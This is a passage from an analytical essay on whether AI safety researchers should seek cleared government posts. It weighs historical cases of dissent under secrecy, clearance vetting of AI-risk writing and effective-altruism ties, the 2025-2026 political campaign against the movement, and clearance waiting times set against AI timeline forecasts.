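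Officials can also delay a complaint. In 2019 an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks. Trump removed that inspector general in 2020 and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025. The law forbids agencies to retaliate against whistleblowers by revoking their clearances, but officials inside the executive branch handle most claims of such retaliation.

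Even a successful complaint reaches only a small audience. Members of the intelligence committees can question officials and push for budget cuts, but they can't freely tell the public what they have learned.

### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

In late 1968, Daniel Ellsberg warned Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter government, how access to secrets would affect his thinking. Ellsberg was a respected analyst of the Vietnam War who had worked for the Pentagon and RAND. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the warning from his memoir, *Secrets*.

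Kissinger would soon get perhaps fifteen or twenty special clearances above Top Secret. Ellsberg predicted that he would first be exhilarated, then feel like a fool for having written about these subjects without knowing the classified information existed. After about two weeks he would get used to it and start to think everyone without it was a fool. He would need another two or three years to learn that the information was often inaccurate and left a great deal out.

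Ellsberg told Kissinger that he would find it very hard to learn from anyone who lacked the clearances. Whenever they gave him advice, he would have to ask himself whether they would still give it if they knew what he knew. Ellsberg said people found this so difficult that they eventually stopped listening. Kissinger would also have to hide what he knew, so he would come to think mainly about what he wanted the other person to believe.

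Ellsberg said he had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself, but in the warning he gave no names and described no decision that went wrong because of it. His memoir also appeared decades later, when he was famous for opposing government secrecy.

The problem Ellsberg described is most likely on subjects where a secret fact could overturn a public argument, such as how advanced China's AI is. It should be less serious on technical questions, since a cleared researcher can check an outsider's experiment without wondering what the outsider hasn't read. A model tester with a Secret clearance would also see far less than Kissinger did. Ellsberg's warning partly supports getting access, because he thought outside critics of presidents had lacked important information.

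### Thomson and the "effectiveness" trap

Officials can keep listening to outsiders and still fail to speak up. Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, drew on five years as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House to explain why doubts about the war had so little effect. He thought an official's most important asset was their "effectiveness", a combination of training, style and connections. Opposing powerful people puts that asset at risk, so officials keep quiet about one decision to keep their influence over a later one. The same reasoning then discourages them from objecting to the later one, and from resigning, because they would lose any chance, however small, of preventing something bad.

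Thomson also described how the government made dissenters feel welcome. When George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate. They asked him to speak from time to time, felt they had given his side a fair hearing, and kept escalating. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted he had enjoyed being called his boss's "favorite dove".

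The White House used doubters to calm its critics. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his working time on public relations for the war, including meetings with angry clergy and academics. A similar worry is that a safety researcher's presence could make a careless AI programme look responsible.

Thomson gives more evidence than Ellsberg because he names people and describes particular meetings and assignments. But he reports only what one participant saw of one war, and he had to guess at some motives, including Ball's. He also concedes that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier.

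Staying quiet for now can therefore be the right choice. But an official who is waiting for a better moment may not notice that they no longer intend to object. A researcher could reduce this risk by deciding, before taking the role, what would make them object formally or resign, and telling a trusted friend.

### The scientists who objected in 1945

Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, who had worked in secrecy for years, opposed dropping the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. Their *Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), dated 11 June 1945, proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They feared that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement, without which they expected an arms race to start by the morning after the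 first demonstration of the weapon. They thought other countries might take three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Secrecy did not stop these scientists from thinking clearly about how other countries would react, which counts against a strong version of Ellsberg's claim. But it did limit who could hear their views. The report was marked Secret, and military censors later inked out some of its words. The panel of four physicists who advised on the bomb's use rejected the report's recommendation. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his advisers found the report unpersuasive.

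Leo Szilard, one of the seven, then wrote a petition to the President, *Szilard Petition* (1945), which seventy other Chicago scientists signed. National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how the project's leaders and its secrecy rules stopped it:

- General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. It passed up the chain of command to Groves himself, who did not send it on to Stimson's office until August.
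- Stimson's assistant filed it as Secret, and neither Stimson nor President Truman saw it.
- At the Oak Ridge site, the military stopped people from circulating the petition because it implied that the project had a usable bomb.
- Many workers didn't know they were building a bomb, so they had no reason to sign.
- At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer, who later lost his own clearance, persuaded Edward Teller not to collect signatures. Teller recalled him saying that scientists had no business meddling in politics.

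The Franck Report was considered and rejected, while the petition never reached the people it was meant for. Neither failure shows that going public would have worked. Doing so would have revealed the existence of a secret weapon in wartime, and the chemist Lilli Hornig thought the military had made its decision well before the petition. But the petition does show the danger of sending a complaint through the person it criticises. Clearance holders can now go to an inspector general instead, although a policy disagreement like Szilard's would probably not count as an urgent concern.

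Signing also had professional consequences. After the war, many of the signers could not get the clearances they needed to work on weapons, while others refused such work on moral grounds. Researchers who remember such cases have a reason to censor themselves.

### Rotblat's silent departure

Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. He left at the end of 1944, when it had become clear that Germany did not have one. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

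According to Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009), officials had a thick file accusing Rotblat of spying and barred him from telling his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos. He first told the full story about forty years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). His colleagues therefore had no chance to consider his reasons while they were still building the bomb, and there is no sign that his departure affected the project.

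Leaving did free Rotblat to spend the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons, and in 1995 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists. So leaving can be right for someone who no longer wants to take part, even if it doesn't change the programme. But a researcher who hopes to warn people by resigning should find out beforehand what they could say, because someone leaving a classified AI project might have to be almost as quiet as Rotblat was.

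### When confidential advice failed

*Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) compares scientists who advised the US government confidentially with scientists who took their arguments to the public. In one of its cases, on missile defence, confidential advice worked for years. President Eisenhower decided against deploying a system to shoot down nuclear missiles after consulting his scientists, and President Kennedy's advisers persuaded him not to deploy one.

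In 1967, advice from insiders failed to stop President Johnson from approving a missile defense system. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara invited everyone who had served as a president's science adviser or as the Pentagon's director of research to meet Johnson. All of them except John Foster, the research director at the time, argued against deployment. But Congress and the military wanted a system, and Richard Nixon was threatening to make it an election issue, so Johnson approved a limited one aimed at China.

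When McNamara announced the decision, he named the scientists who had opposed a large system aimed at the Soviet Union, but he did not mention that all of them except Foster had also opposed the smaller one. Because their advice was confidential, he was able to report just the part that suited him. Hans Bethe, Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, who had all advised the government on the subject, then helped take the argument to Congress and the public.

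Primack and von Hippel give a reason many advisers don't do this. In the book's chapter *The Advisor's Dilemma*, they write that scientists had hardly discussed when an adviser should go public, so new advisers, often under great pressure, copied the confidentiality and team spirit of the officials around them. This observation comes from outside the Vietnam debate and supports Thomson's account, though it is not a measurement.

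### Garwin and the supersonic transport

The JASON physicist Richard Garwin publicly opposed a White House policy on which he had given confidential advice. In 1969 he led a panel of outside experts that reviewed the supersonic transport, a planned airliner funded by the government. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, another chapter of *Advice and Dissent*, the panel told Nixon to end the development contracts and withdraw government support. Nixon went ahead anyway and kept the report secret.

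Congressional committees invited Garwin to testify after Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, mentioned the report in public. Garwin had not leaked it or volunteered to testify. He told the committees how the government had relaxed its contract requirements each time Boeing, the manufacturer, failed to meet them. He also said that one SST would make as much airport noise as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. He later wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited members of Congress who supported the project.

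DuBridge did the opposite. He had advised against subsidising the SST in March 1969, but a year later wrote that he now shared the President's faith that industry would solve the aircraft's problems. He told a congressman, "I am a soldier." He may have changed his mind, but his conduct also fits the behaviour Thomson described.

The physicist William Shurcliff used only public information and did as much as anyone to defeat the supersonic transport (SST). In 1967 he co-founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which grew to about 4,000 members. He worked on it for four or five hours most weekday evenings, sent press releases to some 200 newspapers, and wrote a handbook that sold more than 100,000 copies. Primack and von Hippel credit him more than anyone else with making it impossible to fly SSTs over the United States.

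Insiders made the concern more credible. Russell Train, who chaired the President's Council on Environmental Quality, testified in May 1970 that the planes might damage the upper atmosphere. A Senate aide said Train's testimony made people take seriously a concern they had dismissed as a scare story. In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 against funding the project, and both houses of Congress ended it a few months later.

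Information alone had not been enough to stop the SST. In 1969 a congressman obtained another set of critical government reviews, but they barely affected that year's votes. Congress changed course after environmental groups had made the plane an election issue and money had become tight. Primack and von Hippel conclude that insiders and outsiders were both indispensable. But they wanted government advice to be more open, and the SST, as a dramatic public victory, can't show how often quiet advice works.

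Critics attacked Garwin for testifying against the administration, and Nixon disbanded the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973. Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* says this was probably in large part because Garwin had gone public on the SST and missile defence. If so, the openness that helped defeat a bad project also lost other scientists their access to the President. In Thomson's account, officials stay silent to avoid this kind of loss.

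### How far these cases apply to AI

Garwin's example is encouraging, but most full-time officials could not follow it. He was a part-time adviser with a career outside government, so he didn't depend on the administration for his living. The SST was also a civilian aircraft, so although Nixon could keep the report confidential, its subject was not a military secret. An AI official with alarming classified test results could describe them to Congress in a closed session but not on television.

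Missile defence is a closer comparison because it was a military programme and the scientists knew secrets about it. They could still argue in public that an enemy could easily get past the system. An AI researcher with a clearance could criticise a testing method or a company's published safety case without revealing anything classified.

Congress could stop the SST by refusing to pay for it, whereas AI companies raise most of their money privately. People could also hear a sonic boom. In 1964 the government subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months, and more than 15,000 people complained. Critics of AI can point to real incidents, but they cannot demonstrate a takeover in advance.

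The biggest difference from 1945 is that the public already knows advanced AI exists and can read about its dangers, so a dissenting official can find allies and make most of the argument without disclosing a secret. That would change if governments and companies hid their most capable systems, as Kokotajlo fears. Insiders might then be the only people who knew there was something to warn about, as the Chicago scientists were, and restrictions on their speech would matter far more.

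## How AI-risk writing and community ties are treated in vetting and hiring

Many AI safety researchers have published for years, and some have predicted that AI will kill everyone. Many also know each other through effective altruism (EA), a movement that the Trump administration attacked by name in the autumn of 2026. Sceptics of cleared roles can argue that applicants expose their past to hostile officials for an uncertain reward, while supporters can reply that the clearance rules barely mention opinions.

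Clearance, suitability and political vetting are separate decisions. The clearance guidelines give an adjudicator little reason to refuse someone over lawful writing about AI, but political officials don't need a reason under those guidelines to reject or remove someone. In April 2026 they removed the new head of CAISI within four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic.

### What an adjudicator could make of a blog post

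Guideline A, on allegiance, comes closest to a rule about dangerous opinions. It covers people who support or advocate sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition against the United States. It also covers people who sympathise with groups that use violence or other illegal means to influence the government or to stop others from exercising their rights. It doesn't cover predicting an AI catastrophe, nor does it cover signing an open letter or asking Congress to pause AI development, both of which the First Amendment protects.

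Writing about force needs more care. A researcher who argues that states should enforce an AI treaty by military means is proposing a foreign policy, whereas one who urges readers to burn down data centres is advocating a violent crime, and friends who publicly supported that call could have trouble too. Critics can blur this difference. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a hostile opinion piece from March 2024, repeats a claim that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed nuclear strikes on countries that defied an AI treaty, and notes that he denied it. An applicant with similar writing should be ready to show an investigator the original text.

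Guideline A also treats putting another country's interests above those of the United States as a warning sign. Many effective altruists think a foreigner's welfare matters as much as an American's, but that view alone doesn't fit the guideline, because concern for everyone is not loyalty to another country. Still, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens".

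An investigator could reasonably ask any applicant who thinks human survival is at stake what they would do if they came to believe that leaking a secret would prevent a catastrophe. Someone who has written that insiders should leak in such a case probably has a bigger problem than someone who has put the chance of extinction at 50%, because the clearance process is meant to prevent leaks.

The table applies the text of the guidelines to some common cases. Agencies that accept little risk may be stricter.

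| What the applicant has done | Guideline | Likely concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted an AI catastrophe | None | Little or none |
| Called for a pause in AI development | A, only if they advocated illegal means | Little or none |
| Signed an open letter | Usually none | Little, unless the letter supports illegal acts |
| Worked with foreign co-authors | B | Depends on the country and how close they are |
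| Attended an EA group | None | Little or none |
| Worked for a foreign EA charity | B and L | Some, especially if the work continues |
| Used illegal drugs | H | Serious if recent |

### Foreign colleagues, outside work and drugs

Foreign collaborators are more likely to be a problem than opinions are. Under Guideline B, contact with a foreign citizen matters if it creates a heightened risk that someone will pressure or exploit the applicant. Casual and infrequent contact counts for much less. On the SF-86, applicants must list foreign nationals they have had close or continuing contact with in the past seven years and to whom they are tied by affection, influence, obligation or common interests. This could include a regular co-author in London. Applicants must also report many conferences abroad and any advice they gave to foreign organisations, so a well-connected safety researcher may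 have a long list.

Listing many British colleagues is mostly a nuisance, but ties to China are much harder to overcome. According to FAS, the attorney Sheldon Cohen concluded in 2016 that Americans with relatives in China almost never got a clearance, and that the government might as well announce a blanket refusal. His analysis is ten years old and concerned relatives, not co-authors. Still, having parents in Beijing is probably a bigger obstacle for an American AI researcher than having spent a decade predicting human extinction.

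Guideline L covers outside activities that conflict with a person's security duties. It applies to paid or volunteer work for foreign organisations, and for American ones that publish on intelligence, defence, foreign affairs or protected technology. A researcher who edits an AI policy newsletter in the evenings might have to give it up. Doing so usually resolves the concern but further limits their public voice.

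Drug use can disqualify a researcher whose opinions raise no concerns, and adjudicators treat it much more seriously if the person held a clearance at the time.

Security Executive Agent Directive 5, issued in 2016, lets agencies collect an applicant's public social media posts if they are relevant to the guidelines. Agencies may not demand passwords, make the applicant log in to a private account, or send a friend request to get around privacy settings. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the records that agencies may keep about lawful speech, with exceptions that include records the person has authorised.

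A researcher should assume that an investigator can read anything they have posted publicly. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals publishes its decisions in contractors' cases with the names removed, so those applying through a contractor can read how administrative judges have handled comparable facts.

### Why hiding something is worse

Deliberately leaving a relevant fact off the form, or lying about it to an investigator, is disqualifying conduct under Guideline E and can be a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. An applicant who conceals a harmless friendship with a Chinese researcher therefore risks refusal or prosecution over a manageable concern. Correcting the omission promptly, before anyone confronts them with it, counts in their favour.

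Many people with EA ties avoid the label, and they may be tempted to do the same during vetting. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, although her husband had run a philanthropy that funded AI safety work. That is a reasonable answer to a journalist, since the movement has no formal membership, but a security investigator who asks about ties to it needs facts. Applicants should describe their jobs, grants and groups, and let the investigator decide what to call them.

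### Oppenheimer's hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run Los Alamos, lost his clearance in 1954 after officials built a case against him based on his associations, his honesty and his policy views. The Atomic Energy Commission's general manager charged that he had associated with Communists in the 1930s and 1940s and had opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing.

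The commission upheld the decision by four votes to one, a day before Oppenheimer's clearance would have expired. It cited his character and associations and said it was not relying on his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He had lied to security officers in 1943 about an attempt to get information for the Soviet Union, so the case against him wasn't purely political. But officials had known about his lies for years, and it is hard to believe the lies would have ended his career if he had supported the bomb.

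In December 2022, 55 years after J. Robert Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance, ruling that the Atomic Energy Commission had broken its own rules. She did not reconsider whether he should have had a clearance.

In a modern version, an official who has unpopular friends and left something off a vetting form might argue against an AI weapons programme. Other officials who wanted to remove them for that argument could cite the omission instead. Researchers can't control how officials react to dissent, but they can make sure their forms are accurate.

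### Clearances that officials revoked in 2025

The President can bypass the ordinary process. FAS points out that the clearance system rests on an executive order, which the President can change at will. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearances still held by dozens of former intelligence officials who had signed an open letter in 2020. They had written that the release of emails said to come from Hunter Biden's laptop looked like a Russian operation. Trump accused them of using their intelligence careers to influence an election.

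This case is the best evidence that signing a letter can cost someone a clearance. The CIA had even reviewed the letter before the officials published it. But the officials had relied on their intelligence careers to make a claim that helped Trump's opponent weeks before an election. An AI researcher who signed a letter about safety research before entering government is in a very different position, though one who joined a public attack on the President while holding a clearance would be closer to theirs.

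In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. She accused them of offences such as politicising or leaking intelligence, but did not publish evidence against each person. One of the 37 was Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the National Security Agency who worked on AI.

Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the whistleblower in the Ukraine case, sued over the revocation of his clearance, and in December 2025 a federal judge blocked the revocation while the lawsuit continued. But a civil servant who loses a clearance may lose their job long before a court rules.

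The revocations are strong evidence that officials now sometimes withdraw clearances for political reasons, but weak evidence about AI-risk writing, which was not among the stated reasons for any of them. The people affected were also a tiny share of the millions with clearances, and many were already well known to Trump and his allies. The risk of a political revocation is much higher for a prominent official who has publicly opposed the President than for an unknown model tester with an old blog.

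### The objections to Paul Christiano

Hiring disputes can arise even when nobody questions a candidate's clearance. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that staff at NIST, the parent body of the US AI Safety Institute, were close to revolt over plans to appoint Paul Christiano. The staff had learned that the Commerce Department was fast-tracking him, and they objected to his ties to effective altruism and his views on AI catastrophe.

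Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method companies used to turn language models into helpful assistants, and had founded a nonprofit that studied AI alignment. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo went ahead and named him the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024.

The Daily Beast described Christiano's prediction as a coin flip on AI eradicating humanity. In a 2023 post, he had put the chance that most humans would die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20%. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in that time at 46%, but this could happen with most people still alive. He had used the phrase "50/50" in an interview, and critics had little reason to look up the more careful version. Researchers who publish such estimates should expect people to quote the highest number without its definition.

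The case suggests that alarming predictions don't prevent an appointment when the responsible official wants the candidate. But Raimondo served under President Biden, whose administration took AI risk seriously. The reports of a staff revolt also came largely from anonymous sources, so it's hard to tell how many people objected or whether their main complaint was his views or the rushed process.

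### Four days at CAISI

Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, started as director of CAISI on Monday 20 April 2026. The White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, and one said some senior White House figures had not been briefed on his selection.

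The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. That doesn't explain why the department changed its mind after choosing Burns, so the Post's version is more convincing, even though its sources were anonymous. The Associated Press story carried by La Nación later reported that the director had been fired.

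The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, blamed Burns's removal on his association with Anthropic and called the removal an own goal. Ball said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job.

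Burns's previous employer was reason enough for the outcome, and none of these accounts attributes it to his writing, EA or his security clearance. Anyone offered a senior post should ask whether the White House has approved them before they sell shares or move house.

The risk is lower for career staff. Federal law bars agencies from discriminating by political affiliation in most civil service hiring, although a belief about AI risk isn't a party affiliation. In May 2025 the Office of Personnel Management introduced an essay question for many applicants on how they would advance the President's executive orders and policy priorities. Someone who has publicly called for a pause in AI development would find the question awkward to answer under an administration that wants to speed it up.

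### The campaign against effective altruism

In November 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public distrust of AI. He described it as a billion-dollar plot by a shadow network of EA donors, as Roytburg (2025) reported. The attacks became much more frequent in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown.

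*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in mid-September. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Hegseth called effective altruism "defective altruism", according to *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a leader from The Economist reprinted in Hindustan Times.

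The memo on effective altruism began circulating in the White House the following week. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) calls it a White House memo, but according to Curi and Caputo, its author was a political adviser to Trump who didn't work at the White House. The author presented the movement as a fringe cult that had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built its network. The author also dwelt on veganism, abortion and rights for digital minds, without directly tying them to Dario Amodei.

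None of this created a hiring rule. However, Michael, who calls the ideology dangerous, now has a say in federal AI policy because he helps lead the Super Intelligence Force alongside the head of the federal personnel office. An agency can also reject someone without denying them a clearance. If it doesn't offer them a job, nobody sponsors them, and they have no clearance decision to appeal.

The movement's politics make this more likely under a Republican administration. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey that found about 70% of the movement's members lean left. Administration officials complained that Anthropic employed too many liberals and former Biden officials. A change of president might not remove the stigma entirely, since some Democrats dislike the movement too. One Democratic donor with money in an AI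 company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

The label now seems more damaging than the belief that AI is dangerous. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. A researcher who argues for better testing of AI models can therefore make that case to people who would be put off by arguments about shrimp welfare or the moral claims of future generations.

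People in the movement have replied that critics misunderstand it. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that its ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them, and that global health had for years received much more of its money than AI had. Sjir Hoeijmakers of the charity platform Giving What We Can pointed out that the movement has no leader. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay inspired its founders, at first thought the Pentagon's slogan was satire. His *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that donations to the organisations it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives.

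These replies are fair to the movement as a whole but give little help to a safety researcher seeking a government job. Officials object to the movement's AI work, and pointing to its funding of malaria nets doesn't address that objection. The movement also has no leader who can speak for it or promise to change its behaviour.

### What the Stanford Review counted as evidence

The Stanford Review, a student publication, accused effective altruists of a premeditated campaign to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. It linked the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation through the people and funders behind them.

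The article's best evidence concerns publicity. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread, from an account that was less than a week old and had no followers. Three accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo and a lawyer at Encode AI, one of the nonprofits that had supported the letter. Somebody quite likely planned the launch. But arranging press coverage before a public resignation is ordinary, and it doesn't make the warning false or show that the same people planned the earlier events. The article also describes the letter as a call to slow down, but the letter asked for the means to slow down later.

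Much of the article's remaining evidence consists of personal ties, such as a marriage, a former flatmate, a former girlfriend and EA Forum accounts dating back to 2014. It also compares one organiser's political donations with Anthropic's. Few of these facts would matter to an adjudicator working from the guidelines, but a political vetter could collect them in an afternoon. Deleting an old account would not help much, because other people's records and public donation databases would still show the connections.

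### Should a funded network place people in government?

If one group of donors pays for a field's think tanks, fellowships and experts, officials may hear the same view from several supposedly independent advisers and mistake it for a consensus. This can happen even if everyone involved is honest, and it gives critics a stronger argument than guilt by association.

Jason Matheny's career is the critics' main example. In September 2025 Fox News quoted a talk he gave to effective altruists in 2017. An anonymous former Defense Department official accused him of "inserting personnel" who shared his fear of AI into agencies and contractors, and said Matheny had called on people to infiltrate them. RAND, which Matheny now runs, replied that he believed in a wide range of views and wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service. RAND added that it did not study AI through the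 lens of existential threat.

The official's word "infiltrate" fits poorly with advice given in a public talk. But Matheny did tell members of a movement to take government jobs so that they could influence decisions, and anyone who follows such advice should expect questions about whose goals they are serving.

Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) make the argument more concrete:

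- Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown think tank that Matheny had founded.
- Matheny joined the Biden White House in 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan from the same think tank, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.
- Buchanan helped design restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China.
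- Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the restrictions.

In 2024 letters to agencies, Senator Ted Cruz complained about the hiring of AI fellows, arguing that they might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders. *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, an investigation by the conservative student publication The Harvard Salient, claims that the effective altruism network begins on campus, with paid organisers and preferential access to jobs, including at government AI watchdogs.

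Buchanan answered that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and reported only to Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Congress had passed the act to bring technical academics into government, and that Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. The government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary each month, so the think tank's donors did not pay for his White House work. The Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that the ties don't prove anyone dictated policy.

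The export restrictions that critics cite also fit poorly with their charge that the movement puts foreigners ahead of Americans or wants to help China win, because the restrictions were meant to slow China's AI development.

Even so, the critics are right that officials should disclose such ties, and agencies should not rely on a single network for advice. The same rule should apply to other interests. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI until earlier in 2026, had backgrounds in technology investment, according to the Associated Press story in La Nación. A venture capitalist who opposes regulation can have as large a conflict of interest as a researcher whose former employer accepted funding from Moskovitz.

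Agencies can deal with both by checking people's finances, requiring them to stay out of decisions that affect their funders, and hiring from several sources. Excluding everyone who fears an AI catastrophe would remove many of the people who have studied it longest. Researchers can take precautions by keeping a record of their grants, employers and shares, and by selling any stake in an AI company before working on rules that affect it. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

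## Waiting times, AI forecasts and a worked comparison

A clearance is useful only if it arrives before the decisions a researcher hopes to influence. In 2026 a Top Secret clearance took roughly five to eight months on average, and reaching a post with influence usually takes longer. Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research during 2027, which would leave a new applicant almost no time. Others expect human-level AI around 2050, which would make a year's wait matter little.

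### How long a clearance takes

Official figures differ because they count different people. The Performance Accountability Council's figures cover the whole executive branch but have traditionally left out the slowest tenth of cases. On that measure, cases at the level that includes Top Secret took an average of 148 days in January to March 2026, against a target of 75. Cases at the level that includes Secret averaged 85 days, against a target of 40.

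Contractors' staff wait longer. According to ClearanceJobs, DCSA's latest averages for them are 243 days for Top Secret and 197 days for Secret, including the slowest cases. These are the relevant figures for a researcher planning to join RAND or an AI company.

The government-wide wait for a Top Secret clearance has fallen from 220 days in summer 2025, but it may not keep falling, because DCSA's backlog of investigations grew again in spring 2026. In September, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

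DCSA hopes AI will speed up background checks. DiMolfetta's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026) describes its plan to have AI make very small decisions and pass the results to a person. But faster investigations would shorten only part of the wait. For contractors' Top Secret cases, adjudication takes 126 of the 243 days, longer than the investigation.

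All of these figures are rough. A 2025 GAO review found that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate, and that a third of it was off by more than 20%, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*. Some people also wait far longer than the average. In 2022, someone told the think tank CNAS that their hiring had taken more than two years because of government-sponsored fellowships abroad. A safety researcher who has lived overseas could face a similar delay.

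### Starting before the final decision

Many people start work much sooner, because agencies can make a preliminary determination that lets them begin while the investigation continues. From April to June 2026, this took an average of 24 days for Top Secret and 11 days for Secret. About 80% of people going through vetting don't have to wait for the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. That share comes from incomplete data and includes people whose jobs involve no classified information.

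New employees can sometimes start work before they are allowed to see classified material, which requires at least an interim clearance. ClearanceJobs' *What is an interim security clearance?* says agencies can grant one within 5 to 10 days of receiving a properly completed form, while George Washington University puts the wait for an interim Top Secret clearance at one or two months. An expert whom LawAI consulted said some agencies restrict interim holders so heavily that the clearance is of little use.

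### Reaching a post with influence before 2029

LawAI estimates that a Top Secret clearance with SCI takes at least six months and often closer to a year or more. Even expedited hiring takes another three to six months. If hiring and clearance happened one after the other, a researcher who started looking in January 2027 would get access between about October 2027 and the middle of 2028. They would then have to learn the job and earn their colleagues' trust.

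Changing jobs can add delay. Within the Defense Department, DCSA takes up to two days to approve a move by someone already vetted, but another agency may take weeks or months to accept the clearance.

Someone who got their clearance in January 2028 would have a year to work under the current administration before a new president takes office in January 2029. A political appointee would usually have to leave then, while a career official could stay on, although new superiors might ignore their work or value it more.

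The change of administration could also be a faster way in. In January 2025 President Trump authorised interim Top Secret access with SCI for up to six months so that new officials could start work, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. A new president could do the same in 2029. This would mostly help people the incoming team already knew and wanted, so a researcher might gain more from building those relationships in 2028 than from a year in a junior cleared job.

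### How soon the important decisions may come

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published one of the shortest forecasts, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November 2026. It predicts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. "Superhuman" here means that a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

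Their forecast had changed in less time than most clearances take. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because of METR's finding about the speed of progress at Anthropic.

Other forecasts from 2026 are longer:

- In October, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years.
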